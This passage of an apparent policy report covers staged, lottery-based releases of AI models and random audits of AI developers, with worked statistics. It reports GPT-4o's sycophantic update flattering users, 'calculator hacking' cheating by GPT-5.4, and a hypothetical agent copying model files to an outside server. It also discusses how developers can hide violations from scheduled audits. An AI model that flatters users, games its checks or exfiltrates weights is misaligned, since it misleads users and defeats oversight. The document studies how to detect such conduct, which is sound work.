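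The developer should also be able to reverse the release. This means keeping the old model running, with enough spare computing power to return everyone to it, and deciding in advance what would justify a withdrawal. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, the company had to disable both for every customer, but its other models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic complained that the order gave no details of the security concern, and argued that a narrow way to bypass the safeguards did not justify recalling a model with hundreds of millions of users. Fortune (2026) reported that the company restored access to Fable about two weeks later. With a written rule about what justifies a recall, the two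 sides would still have disagreed, but they would have known what the dispute was about.

### Giving every group a random start date

In a stepped design, every group gets the new model, but the developer chooses the order at random. Medical researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial. In the table's example, the developer randomly divides 40 cities into four groups of ten.

| Group | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 |
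|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Old | New | New | New | New |
| B | Old | Old | New | New | New |
| C | Old | Old | Old | New | New |
| D | Old | Old | Old | Old | New |

Suppose each group normally reports 100 scams a week, the new model adds 20, and a shopping holiday in week 4 adds 30 in every group. Group C gets the new model in week 4, and its reports rise from 100 in week 3 to 150. Group D, which still has the old model, reports 130 in week 4, so the new model accounts for only 20 of group C's 50 extra reports. If we had compared only group C's reports before and after the release, we would have attributed all 50 to the new model.

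In week 5 nobody has the old model, so a harm that takes three weeks to appear would show up in group A when no group was left for comparison. The developer should therefore make each step longer than the harm takes to develop, or add a small holdout group that keeps the old model for longer.

One of the experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called phased releases an underused source of evidence. Companies often can't give a new product to everybody at once, so comparing customers who get it early with those who get it later adds little burden. If server capacity or a customer's price plan determines the order, researchers can still learn something, but they have to argue that the two groups were otherwise alike. Choosing the order by lottery takes very little extra work and makes that argument unnecessary.

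### How many users it takes to see a harm

If an event strikes 1 user in 100,000, the developer needs about 300,000 users for a 95% chance of seeing it once. This follows from the formula for sampling logs, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. But one case does not show that the new model is worse, because the old model may cause the same event. To compare two small rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of users needed in each group is about

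(1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁ + *p*₂)/(*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The last column of the table comes from applying this formula to two rates, one twice as high as the other.

| Share of users harmed | Users needed to see one case | Users needed in each group to tell the rate from double |
|---|---|---|
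| 1 in 100 | 300 | 2,300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 23,500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 2.4 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 24 million |

With 2.4 million users in each group, the developer would expect 24 cases under the old model and 48 under the new one. Chance typically moves the difference between two such counts by about √(24 + 48) = 8.5, so a gap of 24 would usually be distinguishable from chance.

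Smaller effects need far more people. To detect a 20% rise, from 1 to 1.2 in 100,000, each group needs about 43 million users. If graders miss half of the cases, all the numbers in the table double. People who are still waiting are easy to include, and with nine of them for every early user, 1.7 million early users are enough to detect the doubling from 1 to 2 in 100,000.

The usual trials of AI's effect on people are much smaller. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with experts had from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. Even if everyone in a 110-person trial used the AI, researchers would have a 95% chance of seeing a harm only if it affected at least 1 person in 37.

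But a small trial can answer questions that nobody should try to answer by releasing a model and counting the attacks. The research group Active Site recruited 153 novices and randomly gave some of them AI models and the others only the internet. The novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks, including steps involved in reconstructing a virus from its genetic sequence. The AI seemed to help with individual steps, but it did not significantly improve success on the three core tasks combined.

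In 2026 a METR researcher published lessons from the trial. Companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The researcher therefore proposes running such trials about twice a year, on several models at once, to check whether the quick tests before each release are still reliable. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, though later ones should be faster. The proposal applies only where a developer can tighten safeguards or reverse the release after bad results.

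A release lottery can therefore measure harms that are fairly common, appear within weeks, fall on the users themselves and leave a trace in the developer's records. Abusive replies and bad advice on everyday matters are good candidates. A lottery can't measure the risk that a model helps somebody start a pandemic, because one case would be a disaster and a trial without any cases would provide little evidence about the risk from the next user.

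### Forecasting harm and setting a budget for it

Developers can estimate some rates of misbehaviour before anyone gets the new model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took past ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details and had OpenAI's new model write the next reply. An AI grader counted the bad replies. The researchers compared these forecasts with what happened after release for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, though, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming the old model's rates would continue.

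The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned calculator hacking, a form of cheating. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2. A small first wave would have exposed this quickly, because 20,000 conversations would produce about seven cases at the real rate and probably none at the forecast rate. The simulation also covers only one new reply per conversation, so it cannot show how people and the model influence each other over weeks. It can still help a developer decide what to look for in the first wave and how many users that wave needs.

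Li and colleagues propose a method for deciding how fast to expand a release. The developer sets a budget for the total extra harm it will accept, compared with the old model, and a small probability *δ* of exceeding that budget. With *T* stages, the probability of exceeding the budget at each stage may be at most 1 − (1 − *δ*)^(1/*T*), which is about 1% for *δ* = 5% and five stages. Before each stage, the developer uses the results so far to find the largest group, up to half of the users, that keeps the probability within this limit.

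A simplified example shows how early results speed up or slow down a release. Suppose the old model causes 1 serious incident per 100,000 users, and the developer will accept at most 50 extra incidents from the new one. At the start, the developer is 99% sure that the new model adds no more than 25 incidents per 100,000 users, so it can release the model to 200,000 users. If those users have two incidents, the number expected with the old model, the developer can be 99% sure that the new model adds no more than about 3 per 100,000. It can then expand the release to roughly 1.5 million users in total. If they have ten, that limit is about 9 per 100,000, and the release can reach only about 550,000 users.

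Li and colleagues designed the method for business losses, which a company can add up and trade against speed. It makes sense for broken features and many kinds of bad advice. For a catastrophe, the only acceptable budget is zero, which means not releasing the model. The method also assumes that one user's access does not affect anyone else.

### Where the comparison breaks down

That assumption often fails for AI, because many harms fall on people who do not use the model. If the new model makes it easier to write convincing scam emails, the victims may have the new model, the old one or no account. A comparison of users could show no difference even if fraud had doubled. Randomising by region helps when victims live near the users, such as when pupils make fake pictures of classmates, but scammers can target people in any country.

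Shared accounts make a difference between the groups harder to detect. If a fifth of the people in the waiting group use the new model on a colleague's or relative's account, the developer needs about 3.9 million users in each group, instead of 2.4 million, to detect a doubling from 1 to 2 in 100,000. Some of the waiting group may also switch to a rival's new model, which the developer cannot see. The experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggest offering participants an amnesty at the end, so that they can admit to breaking the rules and researchers can exclude their data. For a release to millions of people, randomising whole households or organisations is more practical.

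A person who wants to misuse the new model can open more accounts to raise their chance of getting it early. If the first wave contains 1% of accounts, someone with 100 accounts has a 63% chance of getting in, and someone with 300 has a 95% chance. Fixing the list of eligible accounts before announcing the release keeps out new accounts, but criminals can buy old ones. Bans can also distort the comparison. If the developer bans a scammer who has the new model, and the scammer returns through an account in the waiting group, the old model appears to attract more misuse. The developer should link accounts that seem to belong to the same person, and count the scammer in the group where they started.

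If a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't limit them to the first wave of users, because anyone who downloads them can pass them on. A stopping rule therefore can't halt the release. Even withdrawing a hosted model doesn't undo all its effects. For example, a hacker who has used it to find a flaw in a bank's software will still know about the flaw.

### An update that users liked

A well-run lottery doesn't help if the developer measures the wrong thing. In April 2025 OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But the updated model turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company missed this.

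OpenAI judged the update by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. People can enjoy flattery that is bad for them, so these measures were likely to miss the problem. The update had also added thumbs ratings to the training signals, so OpenAI was partly testing the model on the kind of approval it had trained the model to win. A larger trial with the same measures would only have made the company more confident. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the user results were good.

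Better outcome measures would not depend on the user's immediate approval. For example, graders who did not know which model wrote each response could have counted how often each model agreed with a false claim or praised a reckless plan. OpenAI has since promised to block releases over concerns about a model's behaviour even when the user tests look good. It also planned an extra test phase for volunteers, who can help discover a problem but not measure how common it is.

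A slower release would have helped too. OpenAI began the release on a Thursday and finished it on Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If the company had limited the release to 1% of them over the weekend, at most about 5 million people would have used the sycophantic version, which would still have been enough to produce plenty of complaints.

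### Giving the model to defenders first

For some models, choosing the first users at random would be reckless. Anthropic's Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. If 1 user in 100,000 wanted to break into computers, a first wave of a million would include about ten of them, who could attack anyone. In April 2026 Anthropic instead gave the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, including Apple, Google and Microsoft (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026).

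In June it added about 150 more. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any of them could be catastrophic and in most cases could affect more than 100 million people. The company expected many rivals to have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, so defenders had limited time to prepare.

The head start helped defenders find flaws, but fixing them took longer. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Maintainers of open-source software had patched only 75 of the 530 that Anthropic had reported to them. It was still early in the usual 90-day period for repairs, and some overworked maintainers had asked the company to slow down. But in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier found the low number of patches suspicious and criticised the company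 for withholding details.

Vetting also failed to keep out some unapproved users. A handful of people in a private online forum got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced the restricted release, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). They reportedly did not use it for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through one of its suppliers, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026).

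| | Lottery among users | Vetted defenders first |
|---|---|---|
| Main gain | A fair comparison with people who are still waiting | Time to repair flaws before attackers get a similar model |
| Main loss | Some early users may be attackers | Early users are too unusual to show how everyone else will fare |
| Suits | Common harms to users that the developer can reverse | Abilities that help both attackers and defenders |
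| Can go wrong through | Shared and duplicate accounts | Leaks, favouritism and slow repairs |

Without a comparison group, it is hard to tell how much the model itself contributed. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Anthropic model. But Mozilla may also have searched harder or become better at using AI.

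A developer can combine vetting with a lottery. If 300 equally important organisations passed the security checks and Anthropic could support only 150 at once, it could choose the first 150 at random and admit the others two months later. Comparing how many serious flaws each group repaired in those two months would show how much early access helped. If some organisations are clearly more critical, they should go first, and the lottery should cover the rest.

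The developer can also release two versions of the same model. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general use with strong safeguards. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer restrictions, to a small group of defenders. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the latest Mythos model as still available only to vetted organisations. A lottery would suit the safeguarded version, because the developer needs to know how ordinary people use it and how often the safeguards wrongly block their requests.

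### Fairness and consent

A lottery is a fair way to share out something scarce among people with equal claims to it. It also stops a developer from trying a risky model first on customers who are unlikely to complain, such as those who do not pay. But claims are not always equal, and a hospital that hackers are attacking should not have to wait to be drawn.

Early users bear more of the risk, while those in the holdout group miss any improvements. A stepped design limits the wait, and Kelly and colleagues recommend offering the control group access to the AI after a trial. If the new model proves clearly better at something important, such as recognising a user in crisis, the developer should end the holdout early. (Splitting users between two models also hedges against choosing the wrong one for everybody.)

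Kelly and colleagues also call for informed consent, given by an active choice rather than a pre-ticked box. Companies rarely ask for this when they test product changes, and most of 100 million users would not read a long form. A reasonable compromise is to explain in a few sentences that a lottery decides who gets a new model, say what the developer will measure, and let people decline. If they decline before the draw, the comparison stays fair, although it applies only to those who agreed.

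People should also be free to go back to the old model later, but the developer must keep counting them in the group the lottery assigned them to. Otherwise the users with the worst experiences would drop out of the new model's results, which would make it look safer than it is.

Users cannot consent on behalf of people outside the trial, such as scam victims. When a model could seriously harm outsiders, an independent ethics board should review the plan before the first wave. If the developer has good reason to expect serious harm, it should fix the model before releasing it to anyone.

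### Should the launch date be a surprise?

Random dates are useful for audits because a company might otherwise tidy up beforehand. A random launch date would mostly disadvantage defenders. Security teams and software maintainers would lose their warning, while someone who wants to misuse a new model could wait until it arrives. Li and colleagues randomise who gets a product at each stage, and Paskov and colleagues discuss phased releases that vary when different groups get it. Neither team proposes a random launch date.

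In principle, random launch dates could help researchers measure society-wide effects, such as a rise in cyberattacks, because launches would not systematically coincide with other events. But each developer launches only a few major models a year, and rivals' launches would overlap with them, so measuring these effects could take many years.

The case for keeping the date of each group's turn secret is better. If people know they will get a better model next Tuesday, they may save their hardest tasks for it, which makes the new model look worse than it is. The developer can publish the rule for the draw but tell each group its date only when its turn comes.

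Random timing would also be useful for practising a withdrawal. The developer could order the staff on duty, without warning, to return 1% of users to the old model for an hour, and time how long the switch takes. The exercise would show whether the old model still works and whether the right person can give the order on a Sunday night.

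## Measuring violations from random audits

An auditor who reads 60 logs out of a million usually wants to learn about the rest. Suppose the auditor picks the 60 that look most suspicious and finds violations in six of them, a rate of 10%. The rate among the rest could still be 0% or 20%, because the auditor chose the 60 for looking suspicious. If the auditor picks the 60 at random instead, their violation rate can be used to estimate the rate among the rest.

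Even if a targeted audit finds no violations in the worst-looking logs, the other logs may still contain some, because the auditor may not be able to recognise a risky log.

The PCAOB, the US regulator that inspects accounting firms, can test this assumption because it picks most of the audits it reviews by risk and some at random, and the random picks give it a baseline. According to the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025), about 40% of the risk-based picks in 2023 had serious deficiencies, compared with 39% of the random ones, so targeting made little difference. For 2024 the staff expected 37% of the risk-based picks and 19% of the random ones to have serious deficiencies, so targeting seemed to work much better that year. But when lesser deficiencies are included, the random picks did slightly worse in 2024, at 76% compared with 74%.

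### What a clean sample proves

Suppose an auditor draws 60 training runs at random and finds no violations. Some of the other runs may still contain violations. If *p* is the share of runs with a violation, the chance of finding none in the sample is (1 − *p*)^60. This falls to 5% when *p* is 4.9%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 5%. When a sample contains no violations, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs drawn.

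Auditors also miss some violations. If they detect each violation with probability *d*, the upper limit on the violation rate after finding none in *n* items becomes about 3/(*nd*). With *d* = 0.5 and no violations found in 60 items, the limit is about 10%.

| Items drawn, no violations found | Upper limit if auditors miss nothing | Upper limit if they miss half |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 28% |
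| 60 | 5% | 10% |
| 300 | 1% | 2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

A random sample of 60 runs supports almost the same limit on the violation rate whether it is drawn from 2,000 runs or 2 million. An audit contract should therefore fix the number of runs to audit rather than a percentage.

A random audit can easily miss a single catastrophic event. Suppose that in one of a developer's 10,000 runs last year, an agent copied the company's model files to an outside server. That is a rate of 0.01%, far below the 5% limit, and a random sample of 60 runs would have only a 0.6% chance of including that run. The auditor would need to sample 9,500 runs to have a 95% chance of including it. It is better to look for such events with automated searches of every log, and to prevent them by restricting access to the files.

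### Correcting for an uneven draw

An auditor who gives risky items a higher chance of selection can still estimate the overall violation rate by correcting for each item's chance. For example, the auditor might check half of a developer's 200 high-risk training runs and 5% of the other 1,800.

| | High-risk runs | Other runs | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 200 | 1,800 | 2,000 |
| Checked | 100 | 90 | 190 |
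| Violations found | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Runs that each finding represents | 2 | 20 | |
| Estimated violations | 16 | 60 | 76 |
| Estimated rate | 8% | 3.3% | 3.8% |

Of the 190 checked runs, 11 (5.8%) had violations, but this overstates the rate across all runs because the auditor checked so many risky ones. The corrected estimate is 3.8%. Based on the table, nearly four-fifths of the violations appear to be among the ordinary runs, which a purely targeted audit would never have checked.

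Inverse-probability weighting estimates the total number of violations from a random sample of runs. Each violation found counts as 1/*π* violations, where *π* is the run's chance of selection. If a run has a 5% chance of selection, a violation in it counts as 20 when the run is selected and zero otherwise, so on average it counts as one. The method fails if some runs have no chance of selection, because violations in those runs can never be counted. It also fails if somebody swaps runs after the draw, because the recorded chances are then wrong.

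The estimate of 76 violations is much less certain than it looks, because 60 of them are extrapolated from three findings, and one finding more or fewer would change the total by 20. With three violations in 90 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the rate among ordinary runs is 0.7% to 9.4%, or roughly 13 to 170 violations. Adding the 16 from the high-risk group, the total could be anywhere from about 30 to 185, a rate between 1.5% and 9%. The 16 is uncertain too, but this makes little difference. Most violations are probably among the ordinary runs, but this isn't certain, because the low end of their range is 13, which is fewer than the 16 in the high-risk group.

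A simple random draw of 190 runs would have found about seven violations on average, compared with 11 for the uneven draw, but the margin of error would have been about a fifth smaller. An auditor who samples risky runs more heavily therefore catches more violations but gets a less precise estimate of how many there are.

### Workplace inspections by lottery

The best evidence for targeting comes from a lottery that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used between 2001 and 2010 to decide which of many dangerous workplaces to inspect. Researchers compared the workplaces it picked with those it didn't, 13,251 in all. According to Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the study, the main analysis, which the researchers had specified in advance, found that the picked workplaces had 3% fewer serious injuries during the inspection year and the next three. OSHA inspected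 only about 80% of the picked workplaces, which implies a 4% reduction for those it inspected. If inspections made no difference, a result like this would occur by chance about 7% of the time, so the foundation called it highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence.

The same team, which had also studied California's workplaces, later reported a larger effect. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. The 4% figure was not adjusted for inspections at workplaces the lottery had passed over, 24% of which OSHA inspected within three years. This would make inspections look less effective than they are. The longer follow-up may also explain some of the difference.

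In *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), Johnson and colleagues used machine learning to estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries, without more inspections, by inspecting the workplaces where a visit would prevent the most. That would have meant up to 16,000 fewer injured workers over the decade. Inspecting the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have done nearly as well. OSHA had relied on past injury records, which do not always show where conditions are worst today or where a visit would change anything.

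These gains are predictions from old data, but they are large enough to make a purely random schedule look wasteful. However, the researchers could estimate them only because OSHA had used a lottery. If officials had picked the workplaces, nobody could have been sure whether the inspections reduced injuries or the chosen workplaces would have improved anyway. The lottery covered only workplaces with high injury rates, typically two to four times the national average, so its results may not apply to ordinary ones.

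*Updating OSHA Inspection Policies*, a blog post by the Center for Progressive Reform, argues that targeting inspections by reported injury rates sends inspectors to many firms that obey the rules and misses violators that under-report their injuries. An auditor who targeted AI developers by their reported incidents would make the same mistake, because the developer that reports the most incidents may simply have the best monitoring.

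Auditors who use both random and non-random selection need to record which method selected each item. CLEAR's *Technical Notes for Research Synthesis*, part of a US Labor Department review of 27 studies of OSHA's work, gives little weight to studies that combine random and non-random inspections. Some early studies compared firms inspected in spring with firms inspected in late autumn. This stopped working after the Supreme Court's *Barlow's* decision in 1978, because OSHA began scheduling visits earlier in the year for the firms most likely to be unsafe, and the two groups were no longer alike.

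### Recovering tax and estimating evasion

The US tax authority, the IRS, audits suspicious returns to recover money, and separately audits a random sample of about 15,000 returns a year to estimate how much tax people fail to pay. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested whether a single set of audits could serve both purposes. They simulated this using the results of real random audits from 2006 to 2014, letting each method they tested choose 600 returns a year from more than 10,000.

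One method, called greedy, always audits the returns with the highest predicted underpayment and uses a statistical model to estimate underpayment across the whole population. The paper's own method sorts most returns into groups by predicted risk and gives riskier groups a higher chance of selection. It draws at random within each group and weights each result by the inverse of its return's chance of selection. The table includes two versions of this method, the second of which favours risky returns less.

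| Method | Tax recovered | Average error of the estimate | Spread of the error between runs | Audits that recovered less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53% |
| Greedy | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 37% |
| Risk-weighted draw | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 38% |
| Risk-weighted draw, more cautious | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38% |

The risk-weighted draw recovered almost as much money as pure (greedy) targeting and audited far fewer honest taxpayers than a purely random draw. Its errors nearly cancelled out over 20 simulated runs, leaving an average error of 0.4%, but single runs were much less accurate. The risk-weighted estimate was typically off by about 31% in a single run, compared with about 19% for the greedy estimate (combining its average error with its spread).

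Henderson and colleagues still prefer the weighted draw because it has no built-in bias. Its estimates can be too high or too low, so the errors shrink as the IRS does more audits or averages over more years. The greedy method's estimates tend to be wrong in the same direction, and without a random sample nobody would know which direction or by how much. Even the greedy method benefited from some randomness, since every method began with two years of purely random audits.

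An AI auditor with only a few dozen checks should also expect a wide spread in its estimates. In a one-off audit, the auditor may do better to base the estimate on a plain random sample and report the targeted findings separately.

### Twelve random picks per accounting firm

Inspectors of accounting firms pick some audits at random and target others, but they pick too few at random to measure violations well. In 2025 the PCAOB reviewed 64 audits at each of the four biggest US firms, with 48 picked by risk, 12 at random and four through a team that studies emerging problems. The table draws on its four reports, *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP*, *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP*, *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* and *2025 Inspection PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (all 2026).

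| Firm | Audits with serious deficiencies | Of these, picked by risk | Found among the 12 random picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Ernst & Young | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| KPMG | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| PwC | 6 | 5 | 0 or 1 |

For twelve clean picks, the formula for clean samples gives an upper limit of 22%. Pooling all four firms gives 48 random picks and a limit of about 6%, or just under 10% if PwC's sixth case was a random pick. These limits hold only if every audit had the same chance of being drawn, and they cover only what inspectors would have noticed in the parts of each audit they reviewed.

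The PCAOB warns that its selections are not a representative sample. It uses random picks to provide "an element of unpredictability" (PCAOB, *Basics of Inspections*). In 2015 its chairman, James Doty, wondered whether some random selection could also help the board judge how widespread deficiencies were (Whitehouse, 2015). Twelve picks per firm are still too few to judge this for any single firm.

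The current chair, Demetrios Logothetis, wants inspectors to use the firms' own assessments of which clients are risky, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). The firms know their clients well, so this could improve targeting. But it would also give the firms some influence over where inspectors look, which makes random picks more important. Random picks matter more for the same reason when an auditor relies on an AI developer to label its own training runs as high or low risk.

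### When the measured rate falls

The share of Big Four audits with serious deficiencies fell from 20% in the 2024 inspections to 8% in the 2025 inspections. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) estimates the odds of such a fall happening by chance at 1 in 14,000. It suggests that the regulator may have become more lenient, because the government has replaced most of its board and cut its budget. The article describes this explanation as speculation, and the firms had already been improving for two years.

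The measured rate also depends on the detection probability, so ruling out chance does not settle the dispute. If inspectors notice 80% of deficiencies, a fall in the measured rate from 20% to 8% means the true rate fell from 25% to 10%. But the measured rate would fall by the same amount if the true rate stayed at 25% and detection dropped from 80% to 32%. A change in how inspectors choose risky audits could also change the total. The random picks avoid this last problem, but they produced at most five serious findings in 2024 and at most one in 2025, out of 48 each year, which is too few to show much.

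An auditor of AI developers can avoid a similar argument by directly measuring what share of violations its checks catch. For example, two teams can independently check the same random sample. Suppose one team finds ten violations, the other finds eight, and four are on both lists. The second team found four of the first team's ten, so it seems to catch about 40% of violations. If its eight findings are about 40% of the total, the sample contains about 20 violations, although the teams together found only 14. If both teams tend to miss the same violations, the real total is higher. The auditor can also plant harmless fake violations and count how many the teams find. Repeating either test each year would show whether a falling violation rate reflects better behaviour or weaker checks.

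### A rule for mixing chance and targeting

The tax and workplace studies both support targeting most checks while keeping enough random ones to measure violations among the cases not targeted. The auditor could apply the following rule to an AI developer's training runs.

1. Check every run in which a single violation could be catastrophic, without leaving any of these to a draw.
2. Choose the highest violation rate, *r*, that would be acceptable among the ordinary runs, and draw at least 3/(*rd*) of them at random. If *r* is 5% and auditors notice half of violations, this means 120 runs.
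3. Spend the remaining checks on the riskiest runs, drawing at random among them if there are too many to check.
4. Record every run's chance of selection before the draw, and use it to weight the findings.
5. After each round, compare how often the two groups produce violations. If the ordinary runs do so almost as often as the risky ones, the risk scores are adding little, and more checks should go to the random draw. If they do so much less often, some checks can move back, but never below the minimum in step 2.

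In the earlier example, a check finds a violation in 8% of high-risk runs and 3.3% of ordinary ones. Moving 120 checks from high-risk runs to randomly chosen ordinary ones therefore finds between five and six fewer violations on average. That loss seems reasonable in exchange for information about 1,800 runs that might contain 60 violations.

The minimum in step 2 may still be too low to deter violations. Drawing 120 of 1,800 runs gives each run a 6.7% chance of selection. With *d* = 0.5 and the earlier penalty of $200 million, a violation in one run therefore costs the developer about $6.7 million on average. If the developer could gain more than that from the violation, the auditor needs to draw more runs.

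### Many logs, few developers

Suppose auditors draw 1,000 logs at random from each of six developers. The 6,000 logs are plenty for describing how those six companies behaved during the audit period, but six companies are far too few for a general claim about AI developers, because logs from the same company share its managers, software and habits.

The formula for users in the same organisation also applies to logs from the same company. If the correlation between two such logs is 0.1, the 6,000 logs carry as much information about developers in general as 6,000/(1 + 999 × 0.1), or about 59, independent logs. Reading ten times as many logs at each company would raise this only to 60. Each developer is only one observation when the question is whether a company ever switches off its monitoring. If none of the six had done so, the rate among similar companies could still be as high as 39%.

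Pooling can also hide a developer with a high violation rate. If five developers have no violations and the sixth has them in 12% of its logs, the pooled rate is only 2%. Auditors should therefore publish a separate estimate for each developer.

Within one company, logs from the same day resemble each other too. Suppose a developer turned off its monitoring on 18 scattered days last year, and any log from one of those days would reveal this. The auditor can read at most 60 logs.

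| How the auditor draws 60 logs | Chance of including a day without monitoring |
|---|---|
| 60 logs from one random day | 5% |
| Five logs from each of 12 random days | 46% |
| One log from each of 60 random days | 96% |

The auditor should therefore pick both the visit dates and the logs at random, and spread the sample over as many days as possible. If staff cannot alter old logs, one visit is enough.

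## Comparing policies when the facts are uncertain

A regulator needs more than a good estimate of how many violations a developer commits to decide which audits to order next year. The decision also depends on how the developer would behave under a different schedule, which nobody has observed, and on harms and expenses that the violation rate doesn't measure. The regulator can still compare schedules if it decides which outcomes to count and works out how bad they would be under each schedule if it has guessed wrong about the developer.

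### What to count

The most obvious measure of an audit policy is how long a violation goes undetected. Suppose a violation starts on an ordinary day, the developer doesn't hide it, and auditors always notice it. With a fixed audit every twelve months, the violation goes undetected for six months on average. With a constant 1 in 12 chance of an audit each month, the average is about a year, because long gaps are common. But if the developer pauses the violation before every announced visit, fixed audits never find it, while random audits still find it in about a year.

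The average time to detection has to include violations that nobody has found. Burnat and Davidson simulate a company that misreports, and they count an undetected exaggeration as lasting all 12 rounds. If they had averaged only the detected ones, an auditor that caught one obvious case in the first round and missed everything else would have looked very fast.

A month without monitoring on a test project may do less damage than an hour in which someone copies the model's weights, so the harm done matters as well as the length of time. Burnat and Davidson measure exposure from false figures in unaudited rounds separately from exposure from people the company left out of its report. They advise against adding the two, because a company can shift exposure from one to the other. The equivalent for an AI developer would be to separate violations in the logs from activity it never logged.

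False alarms take up honest companies' time and can delay a release. If an auditor uses a test with a 5% false-alarm rate at each of four audits, an honest company has a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. A stricter test can bring this back to 5%, but it also tolerates larger discrepancies. For a reported share of 50% based on 1,000 cases, the allowance for chance grows from 3.1 to 3.9 percentage points, so more small exaggerations pass. Burnat and Davidson found that this correction delayed the detection of some kinds of misreporting.

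Both sides also pay for the audit in fees and staff time. The last drawback is security exposure, which depends on how many outsiders can reach secret material and for how long. Three auditors with accounts for a three-week announced audit have nine person-weeks of access. Twelve auditors whose accounts stay active all year for surprise audits have 624 person-weeks. Most of those accounts sit unused, but a thief needs only one, so the developer should limit what the accounts can open between audits.

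### Why the number of violations found is a poor score

It is tempting to judge an audit policy by its catch. Here are three invented policies.

| Policy | Violations committed | Violations found |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 30 |
| B | 20 | 15 |
| C | 100 | 15 |

Policy A finds more violations than policies B and C, which find the same number. Policy B is still clearly the best of the three. It deters most violations, whereas developers learn to hide them under policy C.

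The economist Manski (2005), in *Search Profiling with Partial Knowledge of Deterrence*, avoids this problem in a study of police searches. Other economists had assumed that the police want as many successful searches as possible for their money. Manski instead adds up the harm from completed offences, the cost of punishing offenders and the cost of searching. Applied to audits that stop a violation before it does harm, the average cost per developer is

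*a* × *v*(*t*) × (1 − *t*) + *b* × *v*(*t*) × *t* + *c* × *t*,

where *t* is the audit rate, *v*(*t*) the share of developers that commit a violation at that rate, *a* the harm from a violation, *b* the cost of punishing one and *c* the cost of an audit. Finding a violation earns nothing in itself. It helps only by preventing harm or by deterring other violations, and the size of the deterrent effect is usually what the regulator doesn't know.

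### Three rules and one table

Suppose a regulator has combined all these costs into a single loss for each schedule. Lower is better, and the numbers are invented.

| | Fixed audits | Random audits | Continuous audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers prepare for announced visits | 100 | 50 | 60 |
| Developers do not prepare | 30 | 40 | 55 |

Fixed audits are cheap and quickly find violations that nobody hides, but they do badly if developers hide violations beforehand. Continuous audits are expensive and expose more confidential information. They do worse than random audits in both rows of the table, so the regulator can rule them out without knowing anything about developers.

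To choose between the other two policies, the regulator could estimate the chance *x* that developers prepare. The expected loss is 30 + 70*x* for fixed audits and 40 + 10*x* for random ones, so the regulator only needs to judge whether *x* is below one in six, in which case fixed audits are better. For alerts and permissions, which a developer can tidy in a day, the chance is probably well above one in six if a bad audit result has consequences. For the skills of safety staff, it may well be lower.

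Regulators who don't trust any estimate of *x* can compare policies by regret instead. A policy's regret is the extra loss it causes compared with the best policy for the circumstances that turn out to hold.

| | Fixed audits | Random audits | Continuous audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret if developers prepare | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| Regret if they do not | 0 | 10 | 25 |
| Largest regret | 50 | 10 | 25 |

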